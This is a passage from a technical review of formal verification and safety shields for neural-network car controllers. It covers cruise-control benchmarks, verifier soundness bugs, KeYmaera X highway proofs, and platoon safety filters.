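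At a steady speed, the condition requires twice the full-braking distance. A car travelling at 25 m/s needs 25 metres to stop under full braking, and it breaks the condition once it is within 50 metres of the obstacle. But the full-braking time assumes braking at 12.5 m/s², about 1.3 times the acceleration of gravity. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 44.6 metres to stop from the same speed, which reduces the margin from 25 metres to 5.4.

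Because the condition only rules out a collision, the car may stop a few centimetres from the obstacle. The reward doesn't discourage this either.

### Four seconds of an eight-second stop

Tran and colleagues proved the condition for 60 steps, or 4 seconds, starting from distances of 97 to 97.5 metres and speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 m/s. They argue that a proof should cover at least the full-braking time, which is 2 seconds at 25 m/s.

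The result shows that the network brakes, because a car that held 25.5 m/s from 97 metres away would break the condition after about 1.8 seconds. But the simulated stop took 8.53 seconds. If the car slowed at an even rate over that time, it would still be travelling at about 13.6 m/s when the proved period ended. With the assumed brakes, full braking from that point would prevent a collision, but the proof does not show that the network would brake fully.

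A longer horizon would close this gap if the computed sets stayed small enough. A proof with no time limit needs an inductive invariant, like the one used for the highway controller in the next section.

### Searching for critical starting speeds

Tran and colleagues also looked for the highest speed at which the network is provably safe. They searched forwards, because working backwards from the collision states is usually impractical with a neural network in the loop. For each range of distances, they began with speeds that passed the analysis, then kept raising the upper limit slightly and rerunning the analysis until it could no longer establish safety. Each run covered 50 steps, or 3.3 seconds.

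The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the steady braking that would stop a car starting at the near end of the range at the highest proved speed.

| Starting distance | Highest proved speed | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 4 m/s | 0.8 m/s² |
| 20–30 m | 7 m/s | 1.2 m/s² |
| 30–40 m | 8 m/s | 1.1 m/s² |
| 40–50 m | 10 m/s | 1.3 m/s² |
| 50–60 m | 15 m/s | 2.3 m/s² |
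| 60–70 m | 19 m/s | 3.0 m/s² |
| 70–80 m | 21 m/s | 3.2 m/s² |
| 80–90 m | 24 m/s | 3.6 m/s² |
| 90–100 m | 26 m/s | 3.8 m/s² |

The proved region covers only gentle stops, especially at short distances. With the assumed brakes, a car 10 metres from the obstacle could stop from 15.8 m/s, but the network is proved safe only up to 4 m/s. One likely reason is that every training run started about 100 metres away, so the network rarely came close to the obstacle at high speed. Imprecision in the analysis may also partly explain the limits.

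The proved region excludes even some of the training conditions. Training speeds went up to 27.8 m/s, but the proof for 90 to 100 metres stops at 26 m/s. In a platoon, a follower only 10 metres behind a stopped truck would be far outside the proved region.

### The cruise-control benchmark

The second case has a moving leader. Tran and colleagues introduced it in the same paper, and the ARCH competition uses it as a benchmark. The network learned by imitating a model-predictive controller, not by reinforcement learning. The competition's version has five layers of 20 neurons and takes as inputs the gap, the relative speed, the car's own speed, the driver's set speed (30 m/s) and the desired time gap (1.4 seconds).

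Both cars obey the same equations:

- rate of change of position = speed
- rate of change of speed = acceleration
- rate of change of acceleration = −2 × acceleration + 2 × command − 0.0001 × speed²

The third equation makes the acceleration follow the command with a lag of half a second, and its last term represents air drag. These are the starting ranges and the commands:

| | Leader | Follower |
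|---|---|---|
| Position | 90 to 110 m | 10 to 11 m |
| Speed | 32 to 32.2 m/s | 30 to 30.2 m/s |
| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |
| Command | −2 m/s² throughout | from the network, every 0.1 s |

For the next 5 seconds, the follower has to satisfy this minimum-distance constraint:

gap ≥ 10 metres + 1.4 seconds × own speed

At 30 m/s, the threshold is 52 metres. The model does not include vehicle lengths, so the gap is the difference between the two positions, which starts at 79 to 100 metres.

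Tran and colleagues tested networks with three, five, seven and ten layers of 20 neurons each, and divided the leader's starting positions into ten 2-metre ranges. Only the five-layer network passed in all ten ranges, which took about 51 minutes of computing in total. The three-layer network passed in nine, the seven-layer network in seven and the ten-layer network in five. The verdict for the remaining ranges was "uncertain".

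In random simulations, no network let the gap fall below the threshold when the leader started at 70 metres or more. When the leader started between 65 and 70 metres, all four networks did so in some runs, even though they braked. The initial gap from those starting positions was 54 to 60 metres, only a few metres above the threshold.

The tools have become much faster since. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, report that all five participating tools verified the benchmark. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues report the same for the four that took part:

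| Tool | Time in 2025 | Time in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| immrax | 0.066 s | 0.120 s |
| JuliaReach | 0.638 s | 0.492 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.525 s | 2.920 s |
| CORA | 3.091 s | 3.176 s |
| NNV | 26.751 s | did not take part |

NNV is the tool that Tran and colleagues had used in 2019, on a less powerful computer.

### How demanding the benchmark is

The figures below are calculated from the published equations and are not competition results. They show what would happen if the follower held its speed. In the worst starting case, the leader is at 90 metres, travelling at 32 m/s, and the follower is at 11 metres, travelling at 30.2 m/s.

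1. The gap at the start is 90 − 11 = 79 metres.
2. Without air drag, the leader's acceleration after *t* seconds is −2 × (1 − e^(−2*t*)).
3. Integrating twice gives the distance the leader covers: 33*t* − *t*² − 0.5 × (1 − e^(−2*t*)). After 5 seconds, this is 165 − 25 − 0.5 = 139.5 metres.
4. The follower covers 5 × 30.2 = 151 metres.
5. The gap is now 79 + 139.5 − 151 = 67.5 metres. Air drag slows the leader slightly more, which reduces the gap to about 67 metres.
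6. The threshold is 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.3 metres.

The follower passes with almost 15 metres to spare. To find when it would fail, set the gap equal to the threshold. After the first few seconds, the exponential term is negligible:

78.5 + 2.8*t* − *t*² = 52.3

The solution is 6.7 seconds, or about 6.6 seconds with air drag. The time horizon ends before the leader's braking affects the verdict.

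The follower could even speed up. With a constant acceleration command of 0.8 m/s², it would reach about 34 m/s after 5 seconds while the leader slowed to 23 m/s, and the gap would still be just above the threshold.

A pass therefore shows that the network doesn't accelerate strongly towards a slowing leader, but not that it brakes in time. The test would be much harder if the leader braked at 7 m/s², because a follower that held its speed would then break the threshold after 3.5 seconds. A longer horizon would also make the test harder.

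A follower that meets the threshold may still be too close for an emergency stop. After 5 seconds, the follower that held its speed has a gap of 67 metres, but the braking formula requires 69 metres with the delay and unequal brakes of the earlier example.

The calculation also helps to interpret the uncertain verdicts of 2019. The verdict on the ten-layer network was uncertain even when the leader started at 98 to 100 metres, where a follower that held its speed would stay about 23 metres above the threshold. The network would have to control the follower quite badly to fail from there, so the uncertainty more likely comes from imprecision in the tool.

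The benchmark is still useful for comparing the tools' speed and precision. However, it has only two cars and six state variables, and none of the competition's networks has more than a thousand neurons, whereas the platoon networks of 2019 had 1,200.

### When tools disagree

The tools don't all analyse the same closed loop. Most assume sampled control, in which the network reads the state at fixed intervals and the command stays constant in between. immrax, which first took part in 2025, assumes continuous control, in which the command changes at every instant. Real vehicle computers use sampled control. If a follower closes on the leader at 5 m/s and its controller updates every 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks by half a metre between commands.

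All the tools gave the same result for cruise control, and the wide margin suggests that the difference hardly matters there. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report conflicting results on two benchmarks outside driving.

One benchmark is a pendulum whose angle has to stay within a given range between 0.5 and 1 second after the start. immrax found that the controller fails, while the other four tools verified it. immrax's developers show a simulated run that doesn't reach the range within half a second. Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different systems, but anyone who saw only "verified" or "falsified" would think one of the tools had a bug.

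The other is attitude control, in which a controller turns a rigid body and must avoid a set of unsafe states. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified it. The results table for immrax lists it as falsified, but according to the text beside the table, the developers "were able to verify the benchmark". The report's discussion is consistent with the table and attributes the difference to continuous control. The benchmark's description is also confusing, because the stated aim is to show that the safety requirement does not hold.

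The 2026 report repeats both the table entry and the conflicting text. Without rerunning the tool, a reader can't tell which is right.

### A perfect score that was wrong

Disagreement between tools at least shows that something needs checking. A mistake is harder to notice when one tool reports "safe" and no other tool can confirm or refute the result.

VNN-COMP is a competition for tools that verify neural networks without a vehicle in the loop. In 2023, Marabou, a well-established verifier, reported that it had verified 100% of the cases in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network. No participant found a counterexample to any of them, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

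Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) responded with *SoundnessBench*, a test whose correct answers are known in advance. They trained networks to give a wrong output at chosen inputs and correct outputs everywhere nearby. A verifier that reports such a network as safe must have a bug.

Most verifiers first run a quick search for counterexamples and stop if they find one, so the planted counterexamples had to be hard to find. During training, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly attacked the networks and corrected every mistake the attacks exposed, apart from the planted ones. After training, they discarded any planted counterexample that stronger attacks could find, which left 206 in 26 networks. They also included ordinary cases so developers couldn't assume every case was unsafe.

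The 2023 version of Marabou, NeuralSAT and alpha-beta-CROWN all gave false "safe" verdicts in the test. Marabou wrongly accepted 90% of the cases with planted counterexamples on one vision transformer and 100% on the other. Its developers again suspected the connection to the external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

The other two verifiers had the same bug because both use the software library auto_LiRPA. Some image networks contain layers that average small blocks of pixels. The library treated neighbouring blocks as if they never overlapped or left gaps, and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have fixed this. CROWN-Reach also uses auto_LiRPA, but the cruise-control network has no such layers, so the bug could not have affected CROWN-Reach's result.

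### What agreement between tools is worth

Five tools that agree provide better evidence than one, but they aren't fully independent. NNV uses CORA to compute the motion of nonlinear systems such as the two cars. CROWN-Reach and immrax both use a method called CROWN to bound the network's output. An error in a shared part could cause the same mistake in both tools that use it.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) warns that a benchmark can hide such errors if its answers come from agreement among verifiers. While developing test cases with independently known answers, the researchers found a bug in another open-source verifier. It affected requirements that can fail in several ways. A verifier should report such a requirement as "safe" only after ruling out all of them.

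Competitions now check more strictly for false verdicts. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a version of SoundnessBench in which every case has a counterexample. In the 2026 edition, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

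The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that fell slightly outside the stated limits, so "safe" and "unsafe" could both count as correct for the same case.

Eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 still gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers and NeuralSAT gave 94. CORA and the overall winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, gave one each. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring a proof with every "safe" verdict. A separate, much simpler program could then check the proof, so users would no longer have to trust the verifier.

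### The network on the vehicle's computer

Even a verifier without bugs may analyse a slightly different network from the one that runs in the vehicle. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of the calculations. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 1 if the computer does the subtraction first, but 0 if it adds the 1 first, because the format can't store 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000.

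*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that an attacker could exploit this. The researchers built networks with hidden faults that appear only with a particular order of calculation or level of precision. Every verifier they tested missed the fault in at least two of the networks. Some verifiers caught the easier faults, but the researchers attribute this to luck.

Another option is to verify the network's code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such problems. Most verdicts were inconclusive and 3% were wrong, although most of the wrong ones seem to have been false alarms.

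Rounding would normally change an honestly trained cruise controller's command by a tiny fraction of a m/s², which matters little when the margin is 15 metres. It could matter for a platoon if the computed reachable set only just clears the threshold, or if the operator gets the network from a supplier it can't trust.

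## A highway driving controller checked with a theorem prover

A proof that covers only a few seconds can't show that a car is safe for a whole journey. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) removed this time limit for a car on a simulated highway. They proved that a rule for deciding which accelerations are safe at any moment is correct, then checked whether two neural networks trained by reinforcement learning always choose accelerations that the rule allows.

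Each network had completed 1,000 test runs without a crash, yet the check found more than 10,000 regions of states in which the network could choose an unsafe action. Using the rule as a shield prevented every crash in the team's tests. The team also found that the simulator differed from its written specification in ways that would undermine a proof about a simulated platoon too.

### The highway challenge

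The ABZ conference, a meeting on mathematical methods for designming software, sets a practical problem for researchers. For the 2025 problem, Leuschel, Vu and Rutenkolk wrote a specification for a highway safety controller. They paired it with highway-env, an open-source driving simulator, and supplied trained driving networks. The conference proceedings, *Rigorous State-Based Methods* (2025), include five case-study papers.

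The challenge has single-lane and multi-lane versions. Prebet and colleagues worked on the single-lane version, where the controlled car can only accelerate, hold its speed or brake.

### Differential dynamic logic

Their proof uses differential dynamic logic, a language for stating and proving facts about systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Prebet and colleagues introduce it with a toy car on a line. The car's position *p* must stay positive. Its controller sets the speed *v* directly, and a negative speed moves the car towards zero. The controller makes a new choice at least every *T* seconds, and it may pick any speed that satisfies this rule:

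*p* + *T* × *v* > 0

The left-hand side is the position the car would be at after *T* seconds at constant speed *v*. If *p* is 10 metres and *T* is 0.5 seconds, the controller may choose any speed above −20 m/s. If it chooses −19 m/s, the car is at 0.5 metres half a second later, and the next speed has to be above −1 m/s.

The rule keeps *p* positive forever. Suppose *p* is positive when the controller makes a choice. If *v* is zero or positive, the position doesn't fall. If *v* is negative, the position is lowest at the end of the interval, and after the full *T* seconds it is *p* + *T* × *v*, which is above zero. The position is therefore positive at the next choice, where the same argument applies, so *p* > 0 is an inductive invariant.

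The logic expresses all of this in one formula:

`T > 0 and p > 0 → [ (v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0); t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T})* ] p > 0`

The part in square brackets is a program, and its pieces have these meanings:

- `v := *` gives *v* any value at all.
- `?(p + Tv > 0)` lets the program continue only if the condition holds.
- `t := 0` resets a clock.
- `{p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}` lets the position change at rate *v* while the clock runs, for at most *T* seconds.
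- The star after the closing bracket repeats everything before it any number of times.

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of this program". The whole formula therefore means that if *T* and *p* are positive at the start, *p* is positive after any number of rounds, whatever permitted speeds the controller picks.

The first two pieces form a control envelope, which describes all the safe choices without selecting one. Any controller that stays inside the envelope is safe, so one proof covers a cautious controller, an aggressive one and a neural network. The envelope always permits a speed of zero, so the formula can't be true merely because the program has no runs.

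### The rule for following a car

The model for the challenge has two cars on a straight lane. It makes these assumptions:

- Both speeds stay between zero and a limit *V*.
- The other car may change its acceleration at any moment, and may brake as hard as *B*.
- The controlled car can always brake at *b* or harder. Its braking force may vary between *b* and *B*.
- The controller acts at irregular times, never more than *T* seconds apart.
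- Each car has length *L*, and the distance between the two positions must never fall below *L*.

The minimum-distance constraint keeps the vehicles' positions at least one car length, *L*, apart, which only rules out contact. But the proof holds for every positive *L*, so an operator who wants a gap of at least 5 metres can add 5 metres to *L*.

Suppose the controlled car follows at speed *v*, the car ahead drives at *u*, and the controller wants to apply an acceleration *a*. It may do so if the gap is larger than this:

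required gap = *T* × *v* + ½ × *a* × *T*² + (*v* + *a* × *T*)² / (2 × *b*) − *u*² / (2 × *B*)

Prebet and colleagues write the condition as a comparison of stopping points, but rearranging it gives the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula, with *T* as the response time. One difference is that *a* is the acceleration the controller is about to apply, which is less restrictive than assuming the hardest possible acceleration. The condition is simpler in two cases. A car that brakes at *b* or harder needs a gap of only the difference between the two braking distances, and a car that will stop within *T* seconds needs only enough room for that stop.

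With both cars at 25 m/s, *T* at 0.5 seconds, *b* at 5 m/s² and *B* at 7 m/s², the controller needs these gaps:

| Chosen action | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 35.7 m |
| Hold speed | 30.4 m |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 22.7 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² or harder | 17.9 m |

If the gap is too small for the chosen action, the envelope replaces it with braking at *b* or harder.

Under the car-following theorem, the cars never collide if the starting gap is larger than the gap calculated for hard braking and the controller acts immediately. With a smaller starting gap, a crash could be unavoidable if the car ahead braked fully and the follower's brakes delivered only *b*.

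The proof shows that the follower's stopping point stays behind the leader's. While the follower brakes at *b*, its stopping point doesn't move. The leader's stopping point is calculated for braking at *B*, so it moves forward if the leader brakes less hard or not at all. Between decisions, the invariant also requires enough room for the time left until the controller must act again.

Comparing stopping points can miss a collision partway through a stop, as in the earlier example of a follower with stronger brakes than the leader. The model rules this out by requiring *b* ≤ *B*. If the cars were about to touch, the invariant would require *v*² / (2 × *b*) < *u*² / (2 × *B*). Because *b* ≤ *B*, the follower would then be slower than the leader, so the gap would be growing.

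A separate theorem covers the case where the other car is behind the controlled car. The car behind may accelerate up to the speed limit, so the controlled car needs enough room to speed up and stay ahead. Prebet and colleagues reused the braking argument by describing the motion from the viewpoint of an observer travelling at the speed limit, *V*. To this observer, both cars move backwards, and each stops when it reaches the speed limit.

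The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks all the proofs in the paper in about three minutes. The same prover earlier confirmed a version of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rule.

### Three ways to use the envelope

The networks for the challenge score each of three actions (brake, hold speed or accelerate), and the car takes the one with the highest score. A method called ModelPlex converts the envelope into inequalities that a computer can evaluate from the measured state and a proposed action. Prebet and colleagues used these inequalities in three ways.

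One is a shield with a fallback, based on a system called VeriPhy. If the network's action fails the check, the car brakes.

Another shield, called Justified Speculative Control, restricts the network's choice. It removes the unsafe actions and takes the highest-scoring action that remains. Suppose the gap in the example above is 32 metres and the network gives its highest score to accelerating at 2 m/s². The fallback shield brakes, but the restricting shield can hold the speed if the network scores that above braking.

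The remaining option is to prove before deployment that the network never needs correcting. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer developed a method for this, VerSAILLE, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. It looks for any state in the invariant where the network's action fails the check. If no such state exists, the network stays inside the envelope, and the theorem with no time limit applies to it directly.

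For the toy car, the network would have to satisfy *p* + *T* × *v* > 0 at every positive *p*. If *T* is 0.5 seconds, a network that computes *v* = −1.5 × *p* satisfies the condition, because the left-hand side is 0.25 × *p*. A network that computes *v* = −3 × *p* violates it at every positive *p*, because the left-hand side is −0.5 × *p*.

VerSAILLE examines one decision at a time. It doesn't have to follow sets of states through the motion, so errors can't build up from step to step as they do in reachability analysis. However, the conditions for real cars contain squared speeds, and standard neural network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues wrote a tool, NCubeV, that works around this:

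1. Enclose each curved boundary between straight-line approximations.
2. Run a standard verifier to find every region where the network might break the approximate condition. Within each region, the network reduces to a single linear formula.
3. Use an exact solver to check whether the region contains a violation of the original condition, and discard it if not.

If no regions remain, the network is safe. Otherwise, the tool can list all the regions where it is unsafe.

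Teuber and colleagues applied the method to real 270-neuron networks that advise pilots on how to avoid collisions. For intruding aircraft in level flight, they proved two of the eight networks safe and found unsafe regions in the other six. However, the computing time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Two networks that passed their tests

Prebet and colleagues trained both highway networks themselves because the supplied networks' actions didn't match the specification. They trained the larger network, which has two layers of 256 neurons, in the simulator's ordinary traffic. It never crashed in 1,000 test runs there.

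NCubeV took 3.6 hours to analyse this network with one car ahead, and found 14,917 unsafe regions. The team then used example states from these regions as starting points for simulations. In ordinary traffic, 538 runs ended in a crash, and the car could have avoided all of these crashes by braking. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, 3,593 runs ended in a crash.

An unsafe action doesn't always lead to a crash, because the car ahead may not brake, or the network may brake in time at its next decision. The number of regions also doesn't measure how often the network is unsafe. Each region is a part of the state space where the network is linear, and it can be tiny. Prebet and colleagues report how many regions there are but not how much of the state space they fill.

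They then tested the larger network with and without the two shields. Every run began inside the invariant, so the car could always avoid a crash. In the emergency-stop tests, the controlled car could brake only at the guaranteed minimum. The slides for Prebet and colleagues' conference talk include the full results, from 1,000 runs for each combination:

| Car ahead | | Network alone | Braking fallback | Restricted choice |
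|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Average reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Emergency stop | Crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | Average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

In ordinary traffic, the restricting shield did not reduce the reward, while the braking fallback reduced it by 5%. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, the unshielded network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. Its training had included almost no such stops.

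The team tried to fix this with a smaller network of two layers with 16 neurons each, which is also easier to verify. They changed the training so that 80% of the starting states satisfied the invariant. At each decision, a car ahead had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop. They also simplified the problem by setting both *b* and *B* to 5 m/s².

This network had no crashes and an average reward of 16.08 in 1,000 emergency-stop tests. NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car ahead braked hard. We can't tell from the counts whether the smaller network was safer overall, because the two networks divide the states into different pieces, and the second check allowed up to four cars ahead.

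The 1,000 clean test runs don't rule out these crashes, because random tests cover only the kinds of runs they sample. Prebet and colleagues believe the simulator picks its starting states from a small part of the permitted range, so tests and training could miss the same dangerous situations.

### Where the simulator departs from the specification

Prebet and colleagues found several other mismatches as they worked. This table lists the main ones:

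| Specification or model | Simulator | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| The "brake" action slows the car | "Brake" lowers a target speed | Changed the setting and retrained |
| The car ahead may brake fully at any time | Cars ahead rarely brake hard | Added random emergency stops |
| The controlled car may get only weak braking | It always gets full braking | Tested with weak braking, then set *b* equal to *B* |
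| Motion is continuous | Motion advances in short steps | Reran some crashes with finer steps |
| Speeds stay between zero and the limit | Speeds occasionally leave this range | Loosened the shield's speed check |

The first mismatch can reverse the effect of a command. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target speed of 20 m/s. The "brake" action lowers the target to 15 m/s, so the car still speeds up. A proof that assumes the car brakes at that moment does not apply, even if the network picks the right action.

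The other cars rarely brake hard because the Intelligent Driver Model controls them. The model was developed to study traffic congestion, so it wasn't designed to produce the worst case for a following car.

The short steps caused what Prebet and colleagues call Euler crashes. In 181 of the smaller network's crashes in ordinary traffic, and 40 of those with emergency stops, the car would have crashed even if it had braked. This seemed to contradict the theorem, but the crashes under braking disappeared when the simulator used finer steps. The crash caused by the network's own action remained in almost all these cases.

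If a simulator keeps each car's speed constant within a time step, a car braking to a stop travels too far by the distance it would cover in half a step at its starting speed. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a car that brakes to a stop from 30 m/s goes 1.5 metres too far, and a car ahead that stops from 10 m/s goes 0.5 metres too far. The simulated gap ends up 1 metre too small, so the simulator could report a crash that would not happen. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the error is 10 centimetres. When the closing speed is increasing, the simulated gap is too large instead, so coarse steps could also hide a real crash.

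Justified Speculative Control normally includes a check that the surroundings behave as the model predicts. If they don't, the shield stops relying on the proof. In early experiments, the simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched off the shield in most states. The team replaced it with a simpler check that the current state is inside the invariant. This kept the shield working, but its perfect record in the simulator is a test result and doesn't strictly follow from the theorem.

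Prebet and colleagues concluded that highway-env, as supplied, is not a reliable basis for training safe networks. They acknowledged that they had always treated their model as correct and the simulator as wrong, which won't be justified in every project. They changed the supplied "brake" action rather than writing a new model for it because the specification clearly described how the action should work.

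### What this means for a simulated platoon

A platoon proof and simulation can differ in the same ways. If the simulated leader never brakes hard, as in the 100-vehicle test of the controller trained with a Lyapunov function, a collision-free run is little evidence for a proof that covers emergency stops. The 2019 platoon tests avoided this kind of mismatch only because they used the same equations as the proof.

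Small errors also matter more when vehicles drive close together. An error of 1 metre is minor at a gap of 30 metres, but it equals the starting margin in the platoon model that the 2019 work cites.

Mitsch states in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that a proof made in advance is only as good as the match between its model, the training environment and the place where the system operates. Mitsch proposes checking this match continually while the system runs, and suggests comparing the safety margins seen in training with those seen in operation, since a difference could reveal unfamiliar conditions before anything goes wrong. The highway experiments show a practical difficulty with such checks, because an operator has no guarantee to rely on when a check fails most of the time.

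### Other entries to the challenge

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues accepted the supplied networks as unsafe and put a shield around them. The shield uses the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance directly, replacing the network's action with "slower" if the gap is below that distance. Some versions also command "faster" when the gap is comfortably large, or move the car to the right when that lane is free.

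The challenge supplies ordinary networks, trained with a penalty for collisions, and adversarial ones, trained with a reward for causing them. Bombarda and colleagues recorded 210 crashes in 400 runs without the shield, 200 of them with the adversarial networks, and one crash in 800 runs with the shield. That crash happened on a three-lane road with one decision per second. The network's input includes only the four closest cars ahead, and the nearest car in the controlled car's lane wasn't among them until it was too late. No crash occurred in 100 runs with two decisions per second.

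Bombarda and colleagues note that the simulator shows cars only up to 200 metres ahead, which can be less than the required safe distance even with an almost instant response. This limit is a problem for any car-following rule. The theorem, however, assumes that the controller always knows where the other car is.

The most cautious rule, which always assumes that the controlled car is at top speed and the car ahead is standing still, also shows why counting crashes is not enough. Under this rule, the car with the ordinary single-lane network, making one decision per second, travelled an average of only 80 metres in 100 seconds, compared with 970 metres without the shield. Once the car had fallen so far behind that no other car was visible, the shield stopped intervening, and the network slowed to a stop by itself. The version with the "faster" command covered 1,440 metres, also without a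 crash.

Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker to verify that their shield issues the right command for each distance. This result is weaker than the highway theorem because it doesn't cover how the cars then move. If they kept the simulator's supplied settings, "slower" may have only lowered the target speed, so the command could in principle have made the car accelerate. They don't discuss this possibility, but their single-lane runs had no crashes.

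Two other entries also rely on checks of the controller's behaviour in the highway environment:

- *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* describes a shield that searches possible futures from the current state while the car drives. To keep the search fast, it looks ahead only as far as the next check. For lasting safety, each check would also have to ensure that a safe action will still exist at the next one.
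- *On the road again safely* (2025) uses a tool called Stark to analyse how well a driving agent copes with disturbances. It relies on statistical model checking, which estimates from many simulated runs how likely a property is to hold.

Vu and Leuschel, who wrote the case study, had worked on shields themselves. In 2024, they and a colleague, Dunkelau, published a method for the same simulator that gives the network a list of permitted actions to choose from. The case study also supplied networks trained to crash, which made it clear that entrants should not assume a trained network was safe.

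### From two cars to a platoon

*Adaptive Cruise Control*, by Loos, Platzer and Nistor, had already extended a two-car proof to any number of cars in 2011. Its following car obeys almost the same rule as the highway car. It may always brake, but it may choose any other acceleration only if the gap is large enough for the worst case until its next decision. The invariant is again that the follower's stopping point is behind the leader's.

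In a line of cars, each car applies this rule to the car directly ahead. Loos and colleagues proved that every car then remains safely behind all the cars ahead of it, however many there are. The key step links their stopping points. Suppose car 1 follows car 2, which follows car 3. Car 1's stopping point under weak braking is behind car 2's under hard braking. Car 2 stops no further forward under hard braking than under weak braking, and its stopping point under weak braking is behind car 3's under hard braking. Car 1 is therefore safely behind car 3 as well.

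Reaction delays accumulate along a platoon without causing a collision, because each gap includes room for its own follower's delay. If ten cars with equal brakes travel at 25 m/s and each reacts half a second after the one ahead, the tenth starts to brake 4.5 seconds after the first and covers 112.5 metres in that time. The nine 12.5-metre gaps between the first and tenth cars add up to exactly that distance.

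Loos and colleagues then let cars join and leave a lane, and finally covered highways with any number of lanes. A car may enter a lane only if it will be a safe distance behind the car ahead and the car behind will be a safe distance behind it. This condition would cover a driver who cuts into a platoon with enough room, but not one who squeezes into a 6-metre gap.

The proof for many cars uses the two-car result, so if an engineer changes the controller, only the two-car part needs a new proof. In principle, a neural network that passed the VerSAILLE check could therefore replace the hand-written follower, and the result would extend to a platoon of any length.

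Several things are still missing, most obviously a network that passes the check, since neither highway network did. The smaller network receives data about several cars ahead, and for its check the team assumed that each car beyond the nearest was faster than the one behind it. That assumption doesn't suit platoons, because it excludes what happens when the leader brakes and the cars near the front slow down first. A platoon version would have to include such states or use a network that receives data only about the vehicle directly ahead.

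The platoon would also have to drop the rule for a car with another behind it, because that rule could place conflicting requirements on a vehicle in the middle. Loos and colleagues avoid this conflict by making only the follower responsible for the gap, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does.

The 2011 proof for many cars assumes that all the cars receive accurate updates at the same moment and that each one knows which car is directly ahead. Loos and colleagues left unsynchronised and inaccurate sensors to future work. The highway model already allows two cars to make decisions at different times, so a combined proof could probably relax the assumption of simultaneous updates.

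The proved gaps are long for a platoon unless the vehicles react almost immediately and agree on a braking limit. The theorem covers such values of *T*, *b* and *B*, but the platoon has to achieve them, usually with a radio link.

Loos, Witmer and colleagues (2013), in *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, studied the trade-off in how long a car allows for a radio update to arrive. Allowing more time makes the car more likely to receive an update, but it also has to plan for a longer period without new information, so it can't safely accelerate as hard.

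## Safety filters for platoons that include human drivers

Some designers of learned platoon controllers rely on simulations alone as evidence of safety. Others add a safety filter, which corrects a learned command if it would let a gap shrink too fast. A group at the National University of Singapore has built such filters for platoons that include human-driven cars. The filters protect an automated car's own gap as long as the car can brake as hard as the filter requires. They make collisions among the human-driven cars behind it less likely, but don't rule them out.

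### A safety result from 200 simulated runs

In *Autonomous Platoon Control with Integrated Deep Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (2022), Liu, Lei and colleagues trained a controller for four vehicles following a leader. Each follower's target gap was a fixed distance plus the distance it travels in one second. The reward penalised gap errors, speed differences, strong commands and jerky driving, but had no separate penalty for a collision.

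A standard training algorithm gave unstable results, especially for the last follower. The team therefore divided a ten-second drive into 0.1-second steps and trained a separate network for almost every step, working backwards from the end. In testing, this cut total penalties by 47%.

They took the leader's speeds from a 45-minute recording of motorway traffic near San Francisco, using 800 stretches of car-following for training and 200 for testing. In the worst test run, the gap fell at most 10 centimetres below its target, and they concluded that "platoon safety is ensured even in the worst test episode".

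If the 200 runs were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that at most about 1.5% of such runs end in a collision. The runs were also very similar, as each began with every follower 1.5 metres further back than its target and closing at 1 m/s, and ended after ten seconds. The team seem to have picked the worst run by total reward, so a gap may have fallen further below its target in another run.

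The recording also doesn't replace a test of an emergency stop. The controller can command at most 2.6 m/s² of braking. If the leader braked at 7 m/s² from 25 m/s, a follower with that limit would need a gap of 76 metres to avoid a collision, even if it reacted instantly, but its target gap is 25 metres plus the fixed distance. Liu and colleagues left delays in the brakes and the radio link to future work.

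### A limit on acceleration from a headway rule

The Singapore group's filters use a control barrier function, which is a function of the state, *h*, that is zero or positive in safe states and gives a limit on the action at each moment. This limit works with any policy, whereas the barrier certificates of 2019 proved that one finished program was safe.

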